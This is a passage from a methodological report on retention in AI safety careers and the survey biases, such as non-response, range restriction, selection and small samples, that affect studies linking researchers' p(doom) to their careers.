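In Greenberg's survey, 45% of respondents had considered cutting back or quitting, but the published results don't show how many went on to do so. Follow-ups of training programmes come closer to measuring retention, because they record what former participants were doing months or years later. The main ones found that between 36% and about 80% were working on AI safety. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in whom the organisers counted and what they counted as safety work.

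### MATS's alumni surveys

MATS gives new researchers a mentor and pays them to work full-time on a project. Its autumn 2026 programme lasted ten weeks and offered housing and $5,000 a month. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and about 120 received offers. People who get in have usually already shown a lot of commitment, so many of them would probably stay in the field even if the programme did nothing for them.

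In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control (limiting the harm that misaligned AI could do) and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%.

Only one respondent (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities, meaning making AI more powerful. Two more alumni chose that answer but replied too late to be included in the statistics. Adding them would give 3 out of 74 (4.1%), but MATS considers that figure misleading because several other alumni also replied late. The categories also overlap, since alumni on safety teams at AI companies generally chose alignment and some also chose capabilities.

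More than half of the alumni didn't reply, and people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it. If everyone who didn't reply had left the field, the share of alumni in alignment work would be 36%, not 78%.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, but the published figures are not reliable enough to use. They appear on a website called *MATS fellow selection* (2026), which names no author or publisher. Someone at MATS or working for it probably produced the site, since it draws on MATS's internal records and recommends changes to the next selection round.

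The website's analysis of alumni outcomes covers 106 of the respondents and is inconsistent. A table lists 83–100% of each cohort at AI safety organisations, while the written summary gives 50–80% or more. The table also lists 50–100% of each cohort at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI. For the latest cohort, it lists 94% at safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs, so nearly everyone would have to be in both categories. Some people might be, if safety teams at these companies count as AI safety organisations, but it seems more likely that the analysis misclassified employers.

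The summary also reports that alumni credited MATS with improving their connections and CVs more often than their skills, but skills rank first in the table. We can't tell which is right without the underlying answers. Even if the figures are correct, they are weak evidence about long-term retention, because about a third of the 106 respondents came from the summer 2025 cohort and its extension, and had only just finished or were still taking part.

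In one recruiting announcement, MATS also reports that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. In another, it gives a figure of about 80% for alumni in general. The first figure is more useful because it excludes recent graduates, who have had little time to leave the field.

### BlueDot Impact looked everyone up

BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses that people can take alongside a job or degree. It received 450 applications for its 2022 alignment course and offered places to 342 people. From the application forms, it estimated that 18 of these people already worked on AI safety. About two years later, it sent out a survey and checked LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blogs to try to trace all 342, including those who didn't answer the survey. It concluded that 123 were now working roughly full-time on AI safety, which is 36% of the 342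 (BlueDot's own post gives 37%).

This method greatly reduces non-response bias, but it can misclassify people. Staff would miss a civil servant who works on AI policy but has no public profile, and they might count someone who left a safety job last month and hasn't updated LinkedIn. The organisers also knew little about who attended the sessions in 2022, so some of the 123 may have taken little or no part in the course.

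The 36% mostly measures entry. BlueDot Impact doesn't report how many of the original 18 still worked on AI safety two years later, which we would need to know to measure retention. Its figure of 105 newcomers is 123 minus 18, which assumes that all 18 stayed. If six had left, there would have been 111 newcomers.

Eighty-five of the 105 had written in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans. BlueDot Impact believes that most of those 20 would not be in the field without the course, although it counts all 20 in its conclusion. ChatGPT was also released during this period and made many more people think about AI, so some of the 20 might have changed direction anyway.

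These records could help test whether stated interest predicts entry, which Gates's follow-up gave reason to doubt. We would also need to know how many of the 324 people who were not yet in the field had expressed an interest. If 250 had, then 34% of the interested people entered, compared with 27% of the rest, which would suggest that interest matters little. If only 150 had, the figures would be 57% and 11%, which would suggest that it matters a great deal.

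BlueDot Impact now has more than 10,000 alumni and advertises on its website that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months". In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programmes, Thomas-Walters (2026) objects that BlueDot gives neither a definition of an impactful role nor a method for this figure. The older follow-up of 342 people is better evidence, although its results look less flattering.

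### Nine fellowships on LinkedIn

Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers nine fellowships that could lead directly to a job. MATS accounts for 218 of them. Most of the other fellowships focus on research, in several cases policy research, and two focus on job placement. Clay's preliminary estimate is that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety.

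Clay made this estimate quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, and considers it roughly right but not conclusive. When a reader asked how "working in AI safety" was defined, Clay replied that there was no formal definition.

The 80% figure could be too high for two reasons. The dataset contains only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has moved to an unrelated career may not list it. It also includes people who were still doing a fellowship. Suppose 100 of the 647 people were current fellows and the 80% was calculated from all 647. All 100 would count as being in the field, so the share among people who had finished would be about 76%.

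About 11% of the people in the dataset took another fellowship afterwards. The share was 7% for MATS and highest for ERA, a research fellowship based in Cambridge, at 20%. Clay thinks this is inefficient because none of the nine fellowships is meant to be much more senior than the others. One reader disagreed, arguing that some people need six months of funding and mentoring to change careers, while others need three.

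Clay also estimated that 4.5% of the fellows, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. That is close to the 4.1% MATS gets by including late replies, but the two categories differ, since Clay's would include a lawyer at OpenAI who doesn't work on capabilities.

### What counts as "still in the field"?

| Follow-up | People counted | Time since the programme | What counted as AI safety work | Share |
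|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | 72 who replied | Under a year to about two years | Alignment or control job or internship, or independent alignment research | 78% |
| BlueDot Impact | All 342 who received an offer | About two years | Public signs or survey answers showing roughly full-time safety work | 36% |
| Clay | 647 with LinkedIn profiles | Varies; some had not finished | Clay's own judgement | About 80% |

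The difference between MATS's 78% and BlueDot Impact's 36% doesn't show that MATS is twice as good at keeping people in the field. BlueDot's course was an introduction, and some people took it without planning a career in AI safety. BlueDot also counted everyone it couldn't find as not working on AI safety, whereas MATS left out everyone who didn't reply.

Whether someone counts as still in the field can depend on the definition. One MATS alumnus was a postdoc working on other topics who still thought about alignment in the evenings. Others wanted to move into government policy, which MATS's two alignment categories don't obviously cover. Thomas-Walters found that some programmes give different figures for the same outcome in different places. Two of the highest shares in the audit were 90% for LASR Labs, which appeared only in recruitment posts, and 70% for the Talos Fellowship, which appeared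 only in a donation appeal.

The field has no agreed boundaries. Kidd, who runs MATS, estimates that it has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time staff, compared with the estimate of about 1,100 at self-described AI safety organisations. Growth may explain part of the gap, but part probably comes from differing definitions of the field. A researcher who moves from a non-profit to the safety team at Google DeepMind is no longer included in the narrower count, despite doing the same kind of work.

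A study of p(doom) and careers should define retention to fit its question. If the question is whether fear of catastrophe keeps people working to prevent it, then an accountant at a safety organisation should count as retained, and so should someone who leaves alignment research for AI policy because they have come to think research alone won't be enough.

### No follow-up compares outcomes with p(doom)

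None of these follow-ups reports participants' initial estimates of the risk, so none can show whether people with higher estimates were more likely to stay. BlueDot Impact asked applicants for their CV, their experience of AI safety and their career plans. MATS's 2024 survey covered jobs, publications and plans. Clay used LinkedIn profiles, which rarely include risk estimates.

MATS may already have data that are nearly as useful. When selecting fellows for summer 2026, it scored each applicant's theory of change, their account of how their work would help. This score is closer to a belief about tractability than to a risk estimate, and it measures the quality or fit of the account more than the applicant's confidence in it. Still, MATS could compare the scores with what fellows are doing two years later. Adding a question about p(doom) to the application form would take almost no effort,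 but applicants would need to know that their answer would not affect their chances.

The 2024 survey includes one rough measure of motivation, the 30% of alumni who would have joined MATS without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suggests that these people are the most likely to have ended up in alignment research anyway. If so, part of the 78% reflects how motivated fellows were when they arrived at MATS. The published results don't show whether those who would have joined without a stipend were more likely to stay in the field.

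### Temporary work is not a stable career

Someone with six months of grant money and someone with a permanent job both count as still in the field on the day of the survey, though their prospects are very different. In MATS's 2024 survey, 21 of the 56 people in alignment work were independent researchers, and some of the other 35 were interns.

A rough calculation with invented rates shows why this matters. Suppose that 90% of people with jobs stay for another year, and that independent researchers live on six-month grants, have an 80% chance of each renewal and leave when the money stops. After two renewals, 64% of the independent researchers would remain. About 45 of the 56 people would still be in the field a year later, compared with 50 if all of them had jobs. At rates like these, a field could lose people quickly even if a survey taken at one point in time found most alumni still working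 in it.

A smaller follow-up gives a better picture of this stage. After the main programme, some fellows can continue their research for another four months. MATS traced 18 of the 36 people who did this in 2024, about five months after they finished. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety and four (22%) were doing some safety-related work. Only one (6%) was at a technical safety organisation. Six were doing independent research, four were studying for PhDs, and three had found no paid work.

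These candidates had already been selected for the extension, which required their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and outside funding. In an earlier survey of 16 people from the same group, almost all hoped to join an existing safety organisation. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab and then did so, though one person took a non-safety technical job at such a company.

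A PhD is also temporary, but it usually provides several years of funding, so a student who studies alignment may be more secure than an employee of a new non-profit. A follow-up could therefore record how many months of funding each person has left, as well as whether they work on AI safety.

Retention is an imperfect measure of motivation because it also depends on funding and working conditions. An independent researcher who applies for grant after grant is probably more committed than an employee who stays because the job is pleasant and pays well. Someone whose grant runs out may leave with the same p(doom) and the same wish to help. A study that didn't separate people who chose to leave from people who lost their funding could find no link between risk estimates and retention simply because funders made many of the decisions.

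### Why might people leave?

The survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand is one of the few sources on obstacles to a safety career. Seventeen respondents worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to. The organiser interviewed 35 people, drew up a list of 15 barriers and then asked respondents to rate each from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The highest-rated barriers were a lack of well-paid local jobs (3.11 on average), a lack of mentoring (3.03) and confusion about how much more they needed to learn (2.72).

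People in policy had more trouble than technical people with jobs (3.46 compared with 2.81) and money (2.92 compared with 1.90). Mentoring was the biggest problem for technical people, at 3.30. There were only 13 people in policy and 21 in technical work, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

Of the 36 people who answered, 26 (72%) felt lonely or disconnected at least sometimes while pursuing their careers, including two who always did. Even more (83%) had feelings such as self-doubt or fear of failure at least sometimes.

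These results describe people who were still trying to build a career in AI safety. Those who had given up and taken other jobs probably did not answer, so the survey shows what makes the career difficult but not why people leave. All 15 barriers on the list were practical, so none applied to a respondent who had lost interest because AI no longer seemed dangerous or because catastrophe now seemed inevitable. The organiser also did not ask for risk estimates.

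Comments from MATS alumni suggest that practical problems and beliefs can interact. One had applied for safety jobs "for years now", had found short-term grants too stressful, and was starting to doubt that their contribution would make a difference. They seem to have become less confident that they could be useful because nobody hired them, and they don't mention a change in the risk. Another described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and thought they would have been less committed to the field without the people they met through MATS.

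Most of the 16 people surveyed from the extension worried about whether they had enough experience and about competition for jobs. Between 30% and 50% of the responses mentioned visas and location, money, or whether research suited them. At most four or five people had doubts that included whether to work on a different cause and whether alignment was "unsolvable". That last doubt is most closely tied to p(doom), because someone who decides that alignment is impossible may both raise their risk estimate and leave the field as a result.

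Kidd agrees that many people can't get in. Rejected MATS applicants include very capable researchers and engineers, some with experience in AI safety, and MATS hires only about 2% of applicants for its own operations jobs. People whom Google turns down can apply to many similar companies, but Kidd doubts that AI safety has enough organisations for rejected applicants to do the same. Kidd also worries that rejection turns people off the cause. If it does, people outside the field could give lower risk estimates in a survey partly because they were rejected and find it more comfortable to believe that the work wasn't so important.

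A study that followed people over time could help distinguish these explanations. If jobs are the main constraint, people with similar qualifications and job offers should leave at similar rates whether their estimates are high or low. If people leave because they stop worrying, their estimates should fall beforehand, and if they leave because they lose hope, their estimates should rise. These last two effects could cancel out in a simple correlation between estimates and leaving, so researchers would need to ask why people left as well as when.

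### Did people leave effective altruism after 2022?

Events in the wider community can also push people away. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and its founder, a major donor to EA causes, was later convicted of fraud. A year later Rethink Priorities surveyed 398 people in the community. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports that 39% had become at least slightly less engaged with EA over the previous year, 29% had become more engaged and 31% had not changed.

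Far fewer had stopped taking part. About 17 people (4.3%) no longer worked on any EA projects, and 5.5% no longer attended events. The most common change, reported by 31%, was to stop using the EA name while still promoting EA projects or ideas. Moss and colleagues warn that these figures probably understate how many people had withdrawn, because those who had largely withdrawn were less likely to answer.

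Becoming less engaged with EA is also different from leaving AI safety. An alignment researcher might stop going to EA conferences because of FTX or a demanding new job, yet do more safety work than before. The survey did not track people's jobs in AI safety, and its published results contain no risk estimates.

Of the 304 respondents who explained their dissatisfaction, 16% named too much focus on AI, existential risk or the long-term future as a very important reason, slightly fewer than named leadership (20%) or scandals (18%). If people who think AI risk is exaggerated leave more often, the average estimate in the community will rise even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 50 members have a p(doom) of 2% and another 50 have one of 18%, for an average of 10%. If 20 of the less worried members leave, the average rises to 12%.

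In the 2022 EA Survey, 5.1% of respondents thought they would probably not stay involved, and more engaged people were more likely to expect to stay. Highly engaged people also give AI risk a higher priority, but this doesn't show that concern about AI makes people stay. If engagement had a correlation of 0.4 with both AI ratings and staying, the correlation between AI ratings and staying could be anywhere from −0.68 to 1. Researchers could test the link more directly with the answers that Rethink Priorities has matched across years.

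## How does the choice of respondents distort the results?

The people missing from a survey can make its average p(doom) too high or too low. Their absence can also create a false link between p(doom) and careers, or hide a real one. The average can be badly wrong even when the link is accurate, or the reverse.

### Non-response

MATS's 2024 survey shows how much nonresponse can affect a result. Its 46% response rate implies that about 85 of roughly 157 alumni didn't reply. Among those who did, 56 worked in alignment. The share of all alumni working in alignment could therefore be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the 85 did, to about 90% (141 of 157), if all of them did.

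The gap between these limits equals the share of people who didn't reply, which here is 54%. A larger survey with the same response rate would have limits just as far apart. MATS would need replies from 90% of its alumni to bring the limits within 10 percentage points of each other.

The true share is probably not close to either limit. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be in alignment work, it would be about 57%. MATS more recently reported a figure of 80% for alumni who graduated before 2025. For this group to reach 80%, about 70 of the 85 non-respondents (82%) would have to be in the field, a slightly higher share than among respondents. That is possible, because the newer figure includes security work and more cohorts, but it would be surprising if people who leave the field are less likely to answer the survey. MATS said in 2024 that it was also looking up where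 each alumnus worked. This information is usually public, and it could narrow the range much more than sending more reminders.

The website that analyses MATS's 2025 alumni survey warns of a strong bias towards engaged alumni and recommends treating the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact. That is a sensible default, but people with good safety jobs may also ignore surveys because they are busy. One critic of AE Studio's survey expected it to miss the most involved researchers for that reason. AE Studio replied that its donations came to about $160 per hour of people's time, and that about 80% of its alignment respondents had funding for their work.

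Most programmes don't publish enough information to calculate such limits. Only two of the 17 programmes in the audit *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* give a response rate for the survey behind their claims. ML4Good, which wasn't in the audit, responded to it by publishing an impact assessment that includes a response rate and an attempt to estimate outcomes for people who didn't reply.

Comparisons between groups are even more uncertain. Suppose MATS had divided its alumni by p(doom), received replies from 46% of each group, and found that 78% of respondents in both were in alignment work. The true share in each group could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, so either group's share could be higher by as much as 54 points.

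Non-response can create a false link between risk estimates and retention if the estimates of people who left the field affect whether they reply. Suppose a survey goes to 100 alumni with high risk estimates and 100 with low ones, and 60 people in each group still work on AI safety. If 60% of those who stayed and 30% of those who left reply, the survey will show 75% retention in both groups, which is too high but correctly shows no link. Now suppose that people who left with high estimates still care about the subject and reply 45% of the time, while those who left with low estimates reply only 15% of the time. The survey will then show 67% retention in the high-estimate group and 86% in the low-estimate group, wrongly suggesting that worry drove people away.

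### Range restriction

Range restriction can weaken a correlation even if everyone in the sample replies. It happens when the sample contains only a narrow band of one variable, such as p(doom). Let *r* be the correlation in the whole population and *u* be the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of p(doom) in the sample, divided by its standard deviation in the population. The correlation in the sample is then

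*r′* = *ru* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)).

If the true correlation between p(doom) and hours worked is 0.40 and the sample has half the population's spread, the correlation in the sample is 0.20/√0.88, or about 0.21. P(doom) would account for 16% of the variation in hours in the population but less than 5% in the sample.

A 10-point difference in p(doom) still goes with the same average difference in hours. But because p(doom) varies less, a larger share of the variation in hours comes from other things, such as health or a good manager. The formula assumes that the relation is a straight line with the same scatter around it everywhere, so it would not apply if motivation rose with p(doom) and then fell.

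Risk estimates among attendees of the 2026 summit varied widely, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Answers spread evenly from 0% to 100% would have a standard deviation of about 29 points. Even if estimates in the wider population varied that much, range restriction would reduce a correlation of 0.40 only to about 0.34 among attendees.

The spread looks much narrower if the ratio between estimates is what matters. The summit's highest answer was 19 times its lowest. In the 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, the middle 90% of specialists' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction from AI ran from about one in a million to 37%, even without the seven people who answered zero. If going from 0.01% to 1% changes people's careers more than going from 30% to 60%, the summit sample leaves out most of the variation that matters.

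Timelines varied much less at the summit than elsewhere. The middle half of attendees' dates for AGI spanned five years or less. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the middle half of the dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120, although that milestone is more demanding. The narrow spread at the summit may have weakened its correlation of −0.25 between AGI date and risk estimate. If a wider group had twice the spread in dates and the same straight-line relation held, the correlation would be about −0.46. Applying the same relation to a wider group is a big assumption, especially since the original figure could be due to chance.

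Respondents' careers can also vary too little. Nearly everyone at the summit already works in or near the field, so a survey there can't show whether p(doom) affects who enters it, however much the estimates differ.

A sample with too many extreme cases inflates the correlation instead. If a survey combines very worried safety researchers with very sceptical academics and includes few people in between, *u* is greater than 1. With *u* = 1.5, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as about 0.55.

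### Conditioning on entry

Surveying only people who have entered the field can also create a link between two unrelated traits. Suppose 400 people are split into four equal groups by whether their risk estimate is high or low and whether they would enjoy safety work. Everyone who has a high estimate or would enjoy the work enters the field.

| | Would enjoy the work | Would not enjoy the work |
|---|---|---|
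| High risk estimate | 100 enter | 100 enter |
| Low risk estimate | 100 enter | 100 stay out |

The correlation between risk estimates and enjoyment is zero among all 400 people, but −0.5 among the 300 who enter the field. People with low estimates join only if they enjoy the work, so everyone in the field with a low estimate enjoys it, compared with half of those with high estimates. Someone who surveyed only the field could easily conclude, wrongly, that high risk estimates make the work less enjoyable.

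Real people are less predictable, and the distortion depends on how the two motives combine. If 80% of people with both motives enter the field, 50% of those with one, and 20% of those with neither, the correlation among entrants is only about −0.10. If 40% of those with one motive enter instead of 50%, the correlation is zero, because each motive then doubles the chance of entry whether or not the person has the other.

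Surveying only people who entered the field can also hide a real effect. In the original example, suppose everyone would work 40 hours a week in a safety job, plus 10 more if they have a high estimate and another 10 if they enjoy the work. Across all 400 people, those with high estimates would average 55 hours and those with low estimates 45. Among entrants, the averages would be 55 and 50, so the effect of a high estimate would look half as large as it is. Comparing only people who enjoy the work would recover the full 10-hour difference. Entrants like Irpan, who moved into safety research with a p(doom) of about 2% and found the problems interesting, would make the effect look smaller.

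Programmes' own selection can cause a similar distortion. MATS ranked summer 2026 applicants to its research track on experiments with AI models by a score weighted 50% on research skills, 35% on technical skills and 15% on soft skills. Applicants with weak technical skills could reach the next stage only by doing well on the other two, so the three kinds of skill are probably less closely correlated among fellows than among applicants. If being very worried about AI also helps someone write a convincing application, worry and skill could appear negatively correlated among fellows for the same reason.

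Asking applicants for their risk estimates would solve this problem only if programmes also followed up with the people they reject. Programmes have those people's contact details, but none of the 17 in the audit has published such a follow-up.

### Survivorship

Surveys of current workers also miss people who have left. Suppose 100 people enter the field with high estimates and 100 with low ones. Sixty of the first group and 30 of the second become severely strained, and four in five of the strained people quit. If nobody else leaves, a survey will find severe strain in 12 of the remaining 52 people with high estimates (23%) and 6 of the remaining 76 with low estimates (8%). The gap between the groups will appear to be 15 percentage points instead of 30, but people with high estimates will seem almost three times as likely to be strained, when they were actually twice as likely.

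Survivorship bias can also exaggerate any link between years of safety work and estimates of catastrophe. If the least worried people are the most likely to leave, it may look as if the work has raised the estimates of those who remain.

Alumni surveys partly avoid the problem of missing people who have left the field, because they start with everyone who took part in a programme. One respondent told MATS that its programme had been slightly negative overall, had made them feel out of place in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement. A survey of people at safety organisations could easily have missed this person. Greenberg's survey also invited former workers, but the invitation appeared on the EA Forum, which many people who have left the field presumably don't read.

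### Which distortions exaggerate a link and which hide one?

The distortion depends on which claim is being tested. The table covers the claims that people with a higher p(doom) are more committed to safety work and that they are more strained by it.

| Distortion | How it could exaggerate a link | How it could hide a link |
|---|---|---|
| Non-response | Worried people who stayed and unworried people who left reply most often | Worried people who left and unworried people who stayed reply most often |
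| Unusual range of estimates | The sample consists mostly of extreme cases | The sample covers only a narrow band |
| Conditioning on entry | Worried entrants seem to enjoy the work less, even if worry has no such effect | Unworried entrants have other strong motives, so worry seems to add little effort |
| Survivorship | Unworried people leave, so commitment and worry seem to go together | Strained people leave, so worry seems less harmful |

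Studies of people already in the field are more likely to understate the effect of p(doom) on commitment than to overstate it. Their respondents vary less in career, and often in beliefs, and the least worried probably have other good reasons to work in the field. A weak correlation between p(doom) and commitment among safety staff would therefore be poor evidence that p(doom) doesn't influence who enters the field. Comparisons between safety researchers and outsiders are more likely to exaggerate the effect, because the two groups differ in so many other ways.

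### Did the 2026 summit represent only one cluster of opinion?

One critic argued that the summit's organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views associated with EA and a few offices where many people in the field work. Attendees read memos by some of the most influential people in that group and answered a poll. The organisers presented the results as the opinion of leaders and key thinkers in AI safety. The critic guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

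The organiser largely accepted the point about invitations but thought the memos had less influence than the critic suggested. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and some that the organisers had initially highlighted received fewer votes. Many attendees had probably thought about these questions long before, or completed the survey before reading the memos. The organiser didn't have full data on this, and agreed that the memos had some effect.

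The memos mattered more for the questions about resources than for p(doom), because several of them argued for more work on people using AI to seize power. Who was invited is a bigger problem for the risk estimates. Another commenter listed five groups with their own views on AI risk, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning researchers and Anthropic. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented. Someone else pointed out that people who worry about AI's present harms but don't expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists, and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

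Including everyone could have raised or lowered the average. If the critic is right that only 30% were included, and the missing 70% had an average estimate of 15%, the overall average would be about 21% instead of 34%. If the missing people averaged 60%, it would be about 52%. MIRI staff gave very high estimates in Bensinger's 2021 survey, while academics in machine learning tend to give low ones, so the effects of omitting both groups could partly cancel out.

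The choice of respondents could still hide a link with careers. People with the highest estimates may be more likely to campaign for a pause than to do research or run an organisation. If the summit included few campaigners, its results would be weak evidence of how p(doom) affects the kind of work people choose. The 59 published answers also come only from attendees who agreed to share them, so they may not represent everyone who attended.

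### Do worried researchers answer AI Impacts' surveys more often?

The survey by Grace and colleagues has the opposite problem to the summit's, because it went to a broad group of AI researchers but most of them didn't reply. AI Impacts, the research organisation that runs these surveys, had 18,459 working email addresses in 2023 and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and about 10% was typical for lists of more than 20,000 people. A normal response rate can still leave plenty of room for bias, and one critic noted that some leading medical journals ask for at least 60%.

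A 15% response rate barely narrows down the true share of concerned researchers if we assume nothing about those who didn't reply. If 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extinction-level outcome, the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 91%. We can get a more informative estimate by assuming how strongly concern affects people's willingness to reply. If concerned researchers were 1.5 times as likely to answer as the others, the true share would be 31%, and if they were three times as likely, it would be 18%.

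In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace gives several reasons to think the bias is small. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts offered $50, which should have attracted people with little interest in the subject. In an earlier pilot, paid invitations had received substantially more replies than unpaid ones. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few people could have quit on seeing questions about extinction.

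In 2023, AI Impacts also compared the demographics of people who replied and people who didn't. Someone who had worked on an earlier survey had suggested this in a discussion of *2022 AI expert survey results*, where a team member said they had no data on selection bias. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied for their first degree in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher risk estimates, so their underrepresentation would have lowered the overall estimates of risk.

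People who answered because they were already worried about AI can't account for the sample's median risk estimate of 5%. The best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had discussed the social effects of smarter-than-human machines a few times at most. Only 10.3% of all respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs.

Sceptics who refuse to take part could still bias the results. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined after reading the questions because many seemed to take an "AI-doomer" perspective. People who opened the survey before declining can have had only a limited effect, since AI Impacts reports that about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. If all of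 them were unconcerned about extinction, counting them would reduce a figure of 40% to 34%. Sceptics who recognised the survey and never opened it are harder to account for.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because it was an email from strangers asking for more work. She suspects that junior researchers are more likely to respond to such requests. She also objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics, which even a 100% response rate would not fix. AI Impacts had already expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, and where it checked, people from the original two had views very similar to those of the full sample.

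The 2023 survey's low response rate probably matters less than critics fear, though it leaves the exact percentages uncertain. It also doesn't justify preferring the less alarming survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had a 4% response rate, according to AI Impacts. If worried researchers were overrepresented in the 2023 survey, the true gap in p(doom) between safety researchers and the rest of the field would be larger than it appears.

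### Do people say what they really think?

Even a representative sample would give distorted results if respondents disguised their views. One researcher who took a survey of alignment and strategy researchers in August 2020 recalled feeling uneasy about giving high probabilities, because doing so might make them or the community look weird. They answered 65% to questions where they expected many respected people in EA to say 10%. They still gave their real views in the survey, which they remembered as anonymous. But in two conversations with people who might be put off, they noticed themselves giving unusually low probabilities that transformative AI would arrive within ten years.

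Bensinger suggested why people might keep high estimates to themselves. They may fear that calling a risk likely, rather than unlikely but worth attention, could make them sound like doomsday prophets instead of careful scientists. They may also be afraid of causing panic, or not want to spend time defending an unusual view. This could help explain why public estimates were mostly lower than those in his survey. Another reader was not convinced, because three earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower estimates than Bensinger's.

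If every researcher reported half their real estimate, the average would halve but the correlation with careers would stay the same. The correlation weakens if only some people hold back. Suppose 100 researchers believe the risk is 65%, and 60 of them choose safety work, while another 100 believe it is 10%, and 40 of them choose safety work. If half of the first group report 10% instead, the difference in the share choosing safety work between people who report high and low estimates shrinks from 20 percentage points to 13.

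Social pressure could also create a link between estimates and careers. At an organisation where most people are very worried, a new employee might be embarrassed to say 5%, while a researcher in an ordinary computer science department might be embarrassed to say 50%. If both privately believed 20% but shifted their answers towards their colleagues' views, a survey would show a difference between safety researchers and others even though their beliefs were the same. To measure this effect, survey designers could randomly tell some respondents that their answers will be anonymous and others that their names will appear beside their answers, then compare the results within each workplace.

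## Can surveys of this size separate cause from correlation?

Most surveys of AI safety researchers are small enough that chance could create or hide a link between p(doom) and careers, even if everyone replied and answered honestly. A larger survey would reduce the role of chance, but it wouldn't show whether researchers' estimates affected their careers or the reverse.

### How much could chance explain?

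*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the write-up of the 2026 summit survey, reports a correlation (*r*) of −0.25 between predicted AGI dates and risk estimates among 59 people (*n*). A confidence interval gives the range of true correlations reasonably compatible with such a result. Researchers usually give a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples.

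Correlations can't go below −1 or above 1, which makes their sampling errors lopsided. The statistician Ronald Fisher devised a transformation that largely fixes this:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)).

For the summit, *z* = ½ ln(0.75/1.25) = −0.255. The standard error of *z*, a measure of its typical sampling error, is 1/√(*n* − 3) = 1/√56 = 0.134. The range within 1.96 standard errors of *z* is −0.517 to 0.007. Converting these limits back to correlations gives a range of about −0.48 to 0.01.

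The true link could therefore be fairly strong or absent. Most of the interval is well below zero, so the result does not show that timelines and risk estimates are unrelated.

The calculation assumes that respondents are independent random draws from a larger group and that both variables roughly follow a bell curve. But the organisers chose whom to invite, some attendees answered after reading the same memos, and the risk estimates were skewed. The interval therefore understates the uncertainty about safety researchers in general.

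### What could these surveys have detected?

Statistical power is the chance that a study of a given size detects a real effect. Researchers often aim for 80%. They usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. By these standards, the smallest correlation that a survey can reliably detect has a *z* of 2.80/√(*n* − 3). The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% power.

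| Respondents | Smallest correlation detectable with 80% power | Survey of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 0.41 | Bensinger's 2021 survey |
| 59 | 0.36 | *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* |
| About 125 | 0.25 | Berg and colleagues |
| About 780 | 0.10 | None of these three |

Even if the true correlation among people like the summit's attendees was exactly −0.25, a survey of 59 people had only about a 48% chance of finding a statistically significant result.

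A correlation as small as 0.10 could matter. If half of a group had high risk estimates and half of the group stayed in the field, a correlation of 0.10 would mean that 55% of people with high estimates stayed, compared with 45% of the others.

Retention is just as hard to study. MATS received 72 replies to its 2024 alumni survey. If it had also asked for p(doom) and split respondents by their answers into two groups of 36, it could have reliably detected only a retention gap of about 30 percentage points, such as 78% against 48%. It would have missed a 10-point gap about five times in six. Detecting a 10-point gap with 80% power takes about 310 people in each group, or roughly five full cohorts at MATS's current size.

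Small surveys also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 59 people, only correlations of about 0.26 or more are significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, any significant result in the right direction will be at least two and a half times the true value.

These calculations also assume that people report their beliefs precisely, but their answers depend partly on how they read the question. If 30% of the variation in p(doom) answers and 20% of the variation in a measure of effort were noise, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.22. The sample needed to detect it would rise from about 85 people to about 150.

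### Why exploratory surveys produce false findings

Researchers who test many pairs of variables will find some links by chance. Berg and colleagues say they wanted to "cast a wide psychometric net". One of their findings is that alignment researchers who discount the future more heavily, preferring a smaller sum now to a larger one later, were more supportive of theoretical work (*r* = 0.19, *p* = 0.03). Here *p* is the probability that chance would produce a correlation at least this strong if there were no real link, not an estimate of risk.

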